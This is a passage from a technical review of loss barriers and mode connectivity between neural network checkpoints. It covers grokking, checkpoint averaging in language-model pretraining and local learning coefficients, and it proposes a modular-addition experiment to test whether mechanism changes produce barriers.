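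| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different parts of the data go through it at different times. But their grouping guarantees a sharp jump in accuracy. If OLMoE answers a question reliably only from step 490,000, it must have got that question wrong at the previous checkpoint. Accuracy for the whole group therefore goes from 0 to 100% between two neighbouring checkpoints, even if the chance of a correct answer had been rising slowly. The definition of memorization likewise selects passages whose loss stays flat. The shortest delay equals the gap between two checkpoints, so the true delay could be much shorter.

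The evidence of internal change is more informative. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed the experts that carried most of the routing weight in every layer, then counted the edits needed to turn one passage's list into another's. After memorization, this edit distance fell between passages in the same domain, so related passages came to use more similar experts. It fell most steeply in the early layers but rose in the last layer. Each passage's route also became more consistent from one layer to the next.

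Averaged over all domains, the distance shifted only modestly, staying between roughly 525 and 555 edits. It correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (−0.93 to −0.98), whereas the correlations for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. These figures come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. This concern is weaker because distances between passages from different domains showed no steady decline, and a second mixture-of-experts model, trained from scratch, behaved like OLMoE.

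Li and colleagues did not interpolate between checkpoints. The change in routing could produce a barrier because the router selects the highest-scoring experts, so a tiny change in its weights can send a token to a different expert. An averaged router might therefore send tokens to experts that cannot process them well. Measuring benchmark skill along the line is also difficult because the scores come from fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints. Researchers would have to fine-tune every interpolated network in the same way, or measure the loss on correct answers without fine-tuning.

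### Paths between separately trained models

Most connectivity measurements on language models compare finished models from separate runs. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly across directions in a weight matrix. They aligned each pair of models using the symmetries of the architecture, then measured validation loss against the moving baseline. The ranges below cover five text collections.

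| Pair | Barrier on the straight line (nats) | Barrier with one bend (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two AdamW models | 0.26–0.45 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Two Muon models | 0.18–0.43 | 0.01–0.06 |

The alignment method of Theus and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues adapted, does not always bring the straight-line barrier close to zero. Adding a single bend to the path removed most of the remaining barrier.

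A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and no higher than 3.55 at the five points measured in between. Zhang and colleagues also measured how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength across directions, which rose from 60.6 to 139.9 along the path. The loss therefore stayed low even though the structure of the weights changed considerably.

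Different optimizers can still lead to separated solutions in principle. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which AdamW and Muon favour different parts of the zero-loss set of a network with two hidden neurons. Every path between those parts, however curved, reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½. They also prove that, for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions favoured by any one of these optimizers form a connected set.

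*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* extends the straight-line test to much larger models. Its method learns transformations of both networks that lower the loss along the straight line between them without changing either network's outputs, such as a rotation of the internal coordinates that all layers share. The barriers below are in nats on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and are measured relative to the average of the endpoint losses.

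| Pair | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 5.91 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8B models trained on different web text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

In each Pythia pair, one model trained on the original text collection and the other on a version without duplicates. Simpler alignment, which matches the weights without using the loss, hardly helped, leaving a barrier of 4.75 for Pythia 1B. The barrier of 1.53 for OLMo is still large, since the typical probability of the correct token falls to less than a quarter of its value at the endpoints. This barrier could come from a real difference between the two models or from an imperfect search. The paper proves that transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one, yet transforming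 both found lower barriers, so the searches don't always find the best alignment.

Some of the success may also come from fitting WikiText. The alignment was trained on WikiText passages, and interpolated models near the ends of the line had lower loss on WikiText than either original model. For Pythia 6.9B, the loss a tenth of the way along was 0.31 nats below that of the nearer endpoint, then rose by 0.48 nats to the middle. The reported barrier of 0.18 nats leaves out most of that rise because it is measured from the average of the endpoint losses.

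Mixture-of-experts models have a further symmetry, because reordering the experts doesn't change the model's output if the router is reordered to match. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports straight low-loss paths between separately trained mixture-of-experts models after their experts are matched. As with hidden units, such reordering is less of a concern within a single run.

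### Low text loss without the abilities

The aligned Pythia models also show that text loss can fail to reflect damage to particular abilities. The table gives Pythia 1B's accuracy, in percent, on three multiple-choice tests. PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning, while SciQ and ARC-Easy contain science questions.

| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.95 | 83.90 | 56.73 |
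| Interpolated, before alignment | 54.35 | 35.50 | 29.08 |
| Interpolated, after alignment | 56.42 | 64.40 | 37.16 |

Alignment removed 95% of the barrier on WikiText but recovered only about 2 of the 17 percentage points of accuracy lost on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. On SciQ, it recovered 29 of the 48 points lost. Both original models had the abilities, but the interpolated model had lost much of them. Multiple-choice accuracy marks each answer as either right or wrong, so the loss on the correct answers could show a smaller barrier. Even so, a near-zero barrier on ordinary text would be poor evidence that an ability survives along a path.

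Zhang and colleagues connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, both trained on Wikipedia text, and found a small loss barrier on that text. On a collection of stories, part of the same path had a lower loss than the moving baseline.

### Averaged checkpoints as midpoint tests

Developers often average the weights of several checkpoints from one pretraining run because the result can beat the latest checkpoint. The average of two checkpoints is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so if its loss is lower than that of both checkpoints, there is no barrier at the midpoint. An average with higher loss than the later checkpoint is harder to interpret, because this also happens when the loss falls steadily along the line. An average of three or more checkpoints usually lies off the line between any two of them, so it gives only indirect evidence about a barrier between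 that pair.

In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpolated linearly between pairs of checkpoints 500 steps apart, late in the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The loss was clearly lower in the middle than at either end. They compare the loss landscape to a river valley, where training bounces between the steep walls while moving slowly downstream, and an average of several checkpoints lies closer to the river. When they interpolated between such averages instead, the loss fell steadily from the earlier average to the later one.

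In a bowl-shaped region with curvatures H, the midpoint's loss is below the endpoint average by

⅛·dᵀHd,

where d is the difference between the two sets of weights. Singh and colleagues used the same expression for the height of a barrier between two separate minima. The same distance can therefore produce a dip if both checkpoints lie in one bowl, or a barrier if they lie in two.

The learning rate affects the size of the dip, because larger steps leave the network higher on the valley walls. ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging helped consistently while the learning rate was constant. It raised the score of a model with 100 billion weights on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6. Averages from runs with a constant learning rate roughly matched a run whose learning rate had decayed, and averaging helped less once the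 learning rate was very low. *WSM* (2025) derives averaging coefficients that approximate different decay schedules.

Technical reports on other models fit this pattern:

- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes gains of 2 to 4 points over 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was stable, with averaging windows of up to 500 billion tokens.
- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an average of the last six checkpoints, which covered only about 8 billion tokens and beat every checkpoint in the window.
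- The developers behind *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried 22 averages from the final phase, when the learning rate was falling, and did not consider averaging a decisive source of extra capability.

Averaging checkpoints over a long stretch of early training can lower performance. In the ByteDance experiments on a model with 13 billion weights, averages made at 204 billion tokens scored below the unaveraged model when their checkpoints were 16 or 32 billion tokens apart, reaching back to about 60 and 44 billion tokens respectively. Later in training, the same spacings did almost as well as shorter ones. The early failures could reflect loss barriers between checkpoints, but they could also come from including much weaker checkpoints. Giving more weight to recent checkpoints worked best at this stage, as expected under either explanation.

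### Checkpoints on either side of an ability's arrival

A search of preprints found no study that identified when a benchmark ability emerged in a pretraining run and then measured the loss on that ability along a path between checkpoints from before and after, though the search may have missed one. Some of the averaging windows cover hundreds of billions of tokens, so an ability may well have emerged within them. The early ByteDance comparison reports only a combined score over many benchmarks, so gains on other skills could hide a barrier for one. Sanyal and colleagues found a barrier between early Pythia checkpoints, but they measured perplexity on books, which also doesn't isolate a single ability.

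Work on fine-tuned models suggests that connectivity tests should control carefully for the distance between models. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of the language model T5. Connectivity worsened when they trained one copy for longer and kept the other's training time fixed. The distance between copies also grew with training, and the researchers suggest this may partly explain the worse connectivity. Copies trained on separate halves of one dataset remained well connected, whereas the BERT classifiers described earlier formed clusters even within one task.

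Fine-tuned models seem more likely to be connected when they start from the same pretrained network. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* cites an experiment in which image classifiers that started from the same pretrained network had no barrier between them, while those trained from scratch did. Qin and colleagues likewise conclude that pretraining gradually brings the regions of good solutions for different tasks closer together. These results concern fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the pretraining checkpoints are connected.

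A before-and-after test in pretraining would also have to account for the dip in loss that a constant learning rate creates between checkpoints. If bouncing between the valley walls lowers the midpoint loss by 0.05 nats and a change of mechanism raises it by 0.04, the curve still dips and researchers would miss the change. Averaging a few neighbouring checkpoints on each side of the point where the ability appears, then interpolating between the two averages, would remove much of this effect. Each average would need to come entirely from one side, and researchers would have to check that the earlier average still lacks the ability and the later one still has it.

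As in the tests for grokking and induction heads, comparison pairs should be equally far apart in weight space. They should also come from the same stage of the learning-rate schedule. If the loss on the ability's answers, measured along the line between two checkpoints, rises above its value at the earlier one only for pairs that span the ability's arrival, that would be evidence for a barrier linked to the ability. If the loss falls steadily along the line while the exact-match score jumps near the end, the jump probably comes from the scoring.

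## What connectivity adds to circuits and learning coefficients

Most published connectivity tests near these transitions compare networks on the same side of the transition. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) add another such case, from pretraining, in *Beyond Perplexity*. They trained language models with 60 to 350 million weights, using both ordinary training and methods that save computing resources by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer dimensions. They drew straight lines between the weights of models trained with different methods, taken at the same training step.

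| Study | Networks compared | Path and loss | Result | Does the pair span the transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notsawo and colleagues | Checkpoints of a grokking run and the network that had just grokked | Straight line, possibly rescaled so that it misses the target; training and validation loss | Two training-loss minima, one of which also minimizes validation loss; no barrier height | In part |
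| Tian and colleagues | Two separately trained networks, both accurate on the full table of sums | Curved path; loss on the full table of sums | Loss stays below 0.0015 | No |
| Lin and Wang | A grokking run and its branch, both at 95% test accuracy | Straight line; test loss | Barrier falls toward zero for later branches | No |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Pythia 1B at steps 2,000 and 20,000 | Straight line; perplexity on books | Barrier | Probably not |
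| Shivagunde and colleagues | Models from different pretraining methods at the same step | Straight line; validation loss on web text | Barrier grows during training | No |
| *Extra-Merge* | GPT-2 checkpoints 500 steps apart, late in pretraining | Straight line; loss on text | Loss is lower in the middle than at either end | Not tied to any ability |
| Lubana and colleagues | An image classifier before and after training on cue-free images | Straight line after reordering units; loss on images with cues | No barrier if the later network still followed the cue; a barrier if it ignored the cue | Yes, for a planted change |

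Only the planted-cue experiment clearly spans a change of mechanism, and the experimenters caused that change themselves.

Shivagunde and colleagues also measured barriers between consecutive checkpoints of one run, such as steps 1,000 and 2,000. Induction heads may have formed between one of these pairs, but none of the study's 16 metrics measures them. The study calculates barriers relative to the average of the two endpoint losses, so part of any smooth fall in loss counts as a barrier.

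### A loss with two weights

Barriers, learning coefficients and circuit measurements can disagree even in a tiny model. Take the loss

L = w₁²·w₂⁴.

This is the squared error of a network that computes w₁·w₂²·x when the correct answer is always 0 and the mean of x² is 1. The networks with (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both output 0 for every input, so both have zero loss.

On the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the weights are (s, 1 − s) and the loss is s²(1 − s)⁴. It peaks at 16/729, or about 0.022, when s = ⅓. A path through the origin has no barrier. On that path, w₂ falls from 1 to 0 while w₁ stays at 0, then w₁ rises from 0 to 1 while w₂ stays at 0, so the loss is always zero.

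The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks around a solution, and it differs between the two networks. Near (0, 1) the loss is about w₁², so the LLC is ½. Near (1, 0) it is about w₂⁴, so the LLC is ¼. If we allow a loss of up to 0.0001, the strip of acceptable weights is about 0.02 wide at (0, 1) and 0.2 wide at (1, 0).

Along the path through the origin, the LLC stays at ½ until the corner, where it drops to ¼ and remains there. Neither the loss nor the output changes at the corner. The curvature across the strip is 2w₂⁴, so it shrinks smoothly toward zero as the path approaches the corner.

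Each measurement depends on something different:

- The straight-line barrier depends on what happens when the two sets of weights are mixed.
- A curved-path search depends on whether the low-loss region is in one piece.
- The LLC depends on the immediate surroundings of one network, and carries no information about the route to another.
- Circuit measurements depend on the computation inside a network, whatever the loss of its neighbours.

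The toy models from earlier sections are examples of the other combinations. In the four-weight networks, training loss is zero whenever the strengths of the two units add up to 1. Only one direction in weight space breaks that condition, so the LLC is ½ at every solution.

| Pair of networks | Computation | Straight-line barrier in training loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with two redundant features, (1, 0) to (0, 1) | Changes | 0 | ½ at both |
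| Four weights, same rule in unit 1 and then unit 2 | Same | 0.25 | ½ at both |
| Four weights, lookup and then rule | Changes | 0.25 | ½ at both |
| w₁²·w₂⁴, (0, 1) to (1, 0) | Same | 0.022 | ½, then ¼ |
| w₁²·w₂⁴, (0, 1) to (0, 0) | Same | 0 | ½, then ¼ |

A path of zero loss joins every pair in the table, so a search for curved paths would not tell the pairs apart. Tian and colleagues draw a related distinction in their account of grokking. The theory behind the LLC gives a reason to expect long valleys of equally good weights, but path searches are needed to show whether those valleys connect.

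### LLC measurements on grokking networks

In modular addition, a network that has fully learned the general solution has a lower LLC than one that has memorized a table of the same size, once the table is large enough. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the LLC of small trained networks for a range of moduli p. For networks that had learned addition, the estimate grew in proportion to p. For the same kind of network trained on a random table, which it could only memorize, the estimate grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it nearly equalled the number of memorized entries, apart from a constant offset.

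The LLC barely varied with the number of frequencies in the circuit. At the largest modulus, runs learned between four and seven frequencies, but their LLC estimates all lay within about 10% of each other. A network could therefore gain or lose a frequency with hardly any change in its LLC, although Fourier measurements would show the difference.

A network trained on a random table is also an imperfect substitute for a network on a grokking plateau, because the network on the plateau may already contain part of the general circuit. Studying the plateau itself requires estimating the LLC during training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* for a two-layer network with squared hidden units, trained on addition modulo 53. The LLC, estimated from only the training data and averaged over 100 random seeds,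 rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy stayed the same.

Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in LLC as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one. An LLC curve alone can't show that the two basins are separate, because in the two-weight example the LLC falls along a path of zero loss.

Cullen and colleagues' formulas don't explain the fall in the LLC either. For memorization, they treat the hidden layer as frozen and get an LLC of at most pK/2, where K is the number of hidden units. For a typical generalizing solution, they count all the weights and get K(3p − 1)/2, which is about three times as large. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the LLC would rise from at most 27,136 to 80,896. The formulas would predict a fall only if the trained network behaved as though it had at most 343 distinct hidden units. Cullen and colleagues allow for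 such solutions and treat their formula as a reference value.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the LLC could predict how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, estimated the LLC of each before and after, and compared the time to grok with the change in free energy, a quantity that combines the loss and the LLC. The relation was in the expected direction, but the fit was poor.

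A poor fit is unsurprising because, in chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, which the difference between the states doesn't determine. Lakkapragada lists estimating free-energy barriers between regions of weight space as an open problem. Measuring the loss along a path would supply part of that estimate, but a loss barrier leaves out the volume of the regions along the path.

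The largest set of LLC measurements comes from an experiment described on an online forum. Researchers trained 10,000 small networks on the entries shared by the multiplication tables of two 24-element groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Because the training entries fit both tables, a network could generalize to either one. About 93% of the networks learned neither group, 6.5% learned S₄ (the reorderings of four objects) and 0.5% learned the other group.

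The networks that learned S₄ tended to have the lowest LLCs. Those that learned the rarer group had higher LLCs, but still lower than was typical for networks that learned neither. This fits a preference for simpler solutions, but the final LLC also correlated strongly with the final training loss, so the experiment can't separate the two. Many networks that learned neither group also had low LLCs, perhaps because they had found some other simple rule.

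The same researchers tracked the LLC during training on two groups of 120 elements each. Whenever a network learned either group, its LLC dropped sharply as test accuracy rose. In networks that learned neither, the LLC sometimes stayed high and sometimes fell. A falling LLC is therefore weak evidence of generalization on its own.

### Falling LLC, shrinking volume

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, report what looks like the opposite trend. They moved a network's weights in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could go in each before training loss passed a threshold, and converted the distances into a volume. For arithmetic modulo 97, with a threshold of 0.01, the volume shrank steadily during grokking, so by this measure the network went from a flat minimum to a sharp one.

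The two trends are compatible because the LLC describes how volume changes as the threshold approaches zero, whereas Fan and colleagues measured volume at one fixed threshold. For example, the losses w² and 10,000w⁴ have LLCs of ½ and ¼. At a threshold of 0.01, the acceptable weights extend 0.1 on either side of the minimum for w² but only about 0.03 for 10,000w⁴, so the loss with the lower LLC has the smaller volume. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, they extend 0.0001 for w² and 0.001 for 10,000w⁴, which now has the larger volume.

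Nobody has shown that this is the reason for the disagreement, and the two groups studied different networks. Some of Cullen and colleagues' results do fit this explanation. Their estimates of the LLC and the total curvature of the loss rose and fell together until the end of grokking. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature increased.

The shrinking volume can also be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that generalizing networks take up more of weight space in total. Fan and colleagues measured only the region that straight lines can reach from a single network, and there may be many small regions of generalizing networks.

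### Circuit change without a barrier

Suppose the circuit measurements differ clearly between two checkpoints, but training loss stays flat along the straight line between them. This would support a gradual replacement, in which the old and new mechanisms can coexist in one set of weights. It would also be a counterexample to the claim that different mechanisms imply a loss barrier. A more ordinary explanation is that the network's output is close to linear in its weights over that distance, in which case interpolating between almost any two solutions raises loss very little.

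Experiments with two 120-element groups show that a curved path can lead away from a generalizing solution without lowering accuracy on the current training set. The researchers first trained networks on a random sample from one group's full multiplication table until they generalized, then continued training only on the entries that both groups share. About 7% of the networks partly lost the group they had learned, while their accuracy on the shared entries stayed perfect.

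Training loss can also stay flat while a model changes in ways that affect only its later training. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses a model whose grokking time can be predicted from theory. In one experiment, after the model had fitted its training data, the researchers multiplied one component of its state by factors from 0.03 to 30. This changed the training predictions by no more than rounding error, but it shifted the time of grokking in proportion to the logarithm of the factor, as predicted.

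### Barriers without circuit change

If the circuit measurements match at both endpoints but training loss still rises between them, the more likely explanations are reordered or rescaled units, or a curved training path. The loss barrier would then not be evidence of a new mechanism.

A path can curve enough to produce a barrier even when one direction accounts for most of the variation in the weights. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that a single direction accounts for 68 to 83% of this variation over grokking runs on modular arithmetic. For evenly spaced points on the quarter circle in the four-weight example, the share is 96%, yet the straight line between the ends has a barrier of 0.25. Xu's lower percentages are easily compatible with a bend that produces a barrier by itself.

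### LLC change without either

If the LLC changes while the circuit stays the same and no loss barrier appears between checkpoints, that would suggest a change in redundancy. The network would carry out the same computation, but with more or fewer ways to change its weights without raising the loss. This may have happened late in Cullen and colleagues' runs, where the LLC kept falling after training and validation accuracy had levelled off. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network's internal representation. Measuring the circuit at those late checkpoints, and the loss along straight lines between them, could test whether redundancy changed while the computation stayed the same.

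Such a result would first require checks on the estimate itself, because a fall in LLC that disappears under other reasonable settings is weak evidence about the network. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that estimates from the middle of training were much more sensitive to the estimator's settings than estimates from finished networks. A reader of their post also objected that the drop in training loss could explain the change they saw there.

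### Checkpoints and control pairs for a direct test

A test on modular addition could distinguish these cases, because researchers can measure that circuit independently. It could reuse the main setting of Nanda and colleagues, a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Each of twenty runs would have different initial weights and train on a different set of sums.

Runs form their circuits at different times, so checkpoints are better chosen by the two circuit measures than by fixed epochs. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on its Fourier circuit, and restricted loss falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone.

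- **Early plateau:** training accuracy has reached 100%, and excluded loss is at its lowest.
- **Late plateau:** test loss is about to begin its final fall.
- **After generalization:** test accuracy is at least 99%, and restricted loss has levelled off.

Three long lines join these checkpoints, and controls of the same length are hard to find. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that the length of the weight vector had typically fallen to 0.42 of its value at memorization by the time its networks generalized. That shrinkage alone means the weights moved a distance of at least 58% of their length at memorization. Control checkpoints taken from a single phase may never be that far apart.

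The main comparison should therefore use short steps of equal distance in weight space. Starting from the early-plateau checkpoint, researchers would select a new checkpoint each time the network had moved a fixed distance from the last one. That distance should be small enough to fit at least five steps into the period after generalization. Each run then provides pairs of checkpoints within the plateau, across the rise in test accuracy and after it. For every pair, researchers should report how far the training path strays from the straight line between the two checkpoints and how large the step is relative to the weights, as *AlphaWiSE* does for its own endpoints.

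Pairs within the plateau are useful controls for the rise in test accuracy, but the mechanism is probably changing there too, because the Fourier circuit forms at that stage. Other runs can supply cleaner comparisons:

- Runs without weight decay should memorize without generalizing, so they show how high barriers get when no general circuit forms.
- Runs with smaller initial weights can learn the task without a long delay. Manning-Coe and colleagues switched between grokking and steady learning in this way, without changing the data, architecture or regularization. If barriers accompany the circuit in steady runs as well, they are not specific to grokking.
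- The logistic regression studied by Beck and colleagues groks on a convex loss, so the analysis must return a barrier of zero there.

### Measurements along each path

For every pair, researchers would measure training, test, excluded and restricted loss at 51 points on the straight line between the endpoints. Loss is preferable to accuracy because *Grokking in Linear Estimators* shows that a sharp rise in test accuracy can come from the way accuracy is scored. They would measure each barrier relative to the endpoint with the higher loss. Training losses on the plateau are so small that even a thousandfold rise may not matter, so the test needs an absolute threshold. One option is 0.05 nats, about 1% of the 4.73-nat loss from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

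*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Above a certain size, training loss stays low while test loss rises again. Test loss could therefore fall along the line between two checkpoints just because the weights get smaller. To check, researchers can scale the earlier checkpoint down to the length of the later one, without changing its direction, and measure the same four losses. If scaling alone reproduces the curve, the line adds no evidence about a mechanism.

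The training run itself is the obvious candidate for a curved path. Researchers could join neighbouring checkpoints with straight segments and sample between them. When Yao and colleagues inserted 20 points into each gap of a path they had constructed, the highest training loss rose by less than 5.3%. If a spike in training loss breaks the path, researchers could use only the training sums to search for a path with one bend that goes around it. Neither kind of path can show whether the mechanism changed, but measuring the circuits along it would show where the general circuit takes over while training loss stays low.

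Researchers should estimate the LLC at both ends of every step with identical settings. Lakkapragada and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) both studied small networks on addition modulo 53 and used a sampling step of 0.003, a pull of strength 5 toward the checkpoint, and 500 samples. A transformer would need its own settings, which researchers could choose on pilot runs. They could use the two runs that 575-lab has published as pilots, and also to choose the step distance.

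### Results to fix in advance

Three results together would count against a change of mechanism across the rise in test accuracy:

1. In at least 15 of the 20 runs, no step across the rise has a training-loss barrier more than 0.05 nats above the highest barrier after generalization.
2. Excluded loss never falls below 90% of its lower endpoint value on these steps, so every network along the way still depends on the Fourier circuit.
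3. Restricted loss never rises above its value at the earlier end, so the circuit works at least as well throughout.

The first result would not be enough alone, because the linear model with two redundant features changes its computation without any barrier.

The results would support a change if the barrier were higher across the rise than after generalization in at least 15 of the 20 runs, and if excluded loss rose markedly over the same steps. If each period were equally likely to have the higher barrier, 15 or more runs would favour the rise only about 2% of the time. The barriers would also have to remain after researchers reorder the units, rescale the activations and allow for shrinkage. Results that meet neither standard would leave the matter open.

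| Where barriers exceed those after generalization | Where excluded loss rises | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| On the plateau | On the plateau | Barriers follow the change of mechanism, before test accuracy moves |
| Across the rise in test accuracy | Across the rise in test accuracy | The mechanism switches as the network generalizes |
| Across the rise in test accuracy | On the plateau | Barriers come from cleanup, shrinkage or a bend in the path |
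| Nowhere | On the plateau | One mechanism replaces the other gradually, without a barrier |

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, excluded loss rose during the plateau and levelled off during cleanup. If loss barriers between successive checkpoints reflect changes in mechanism, the highest barriers should therefore appear while test accuracy is still near chance, and barriers should be about as high during the sudden rise in accuracy as after it.
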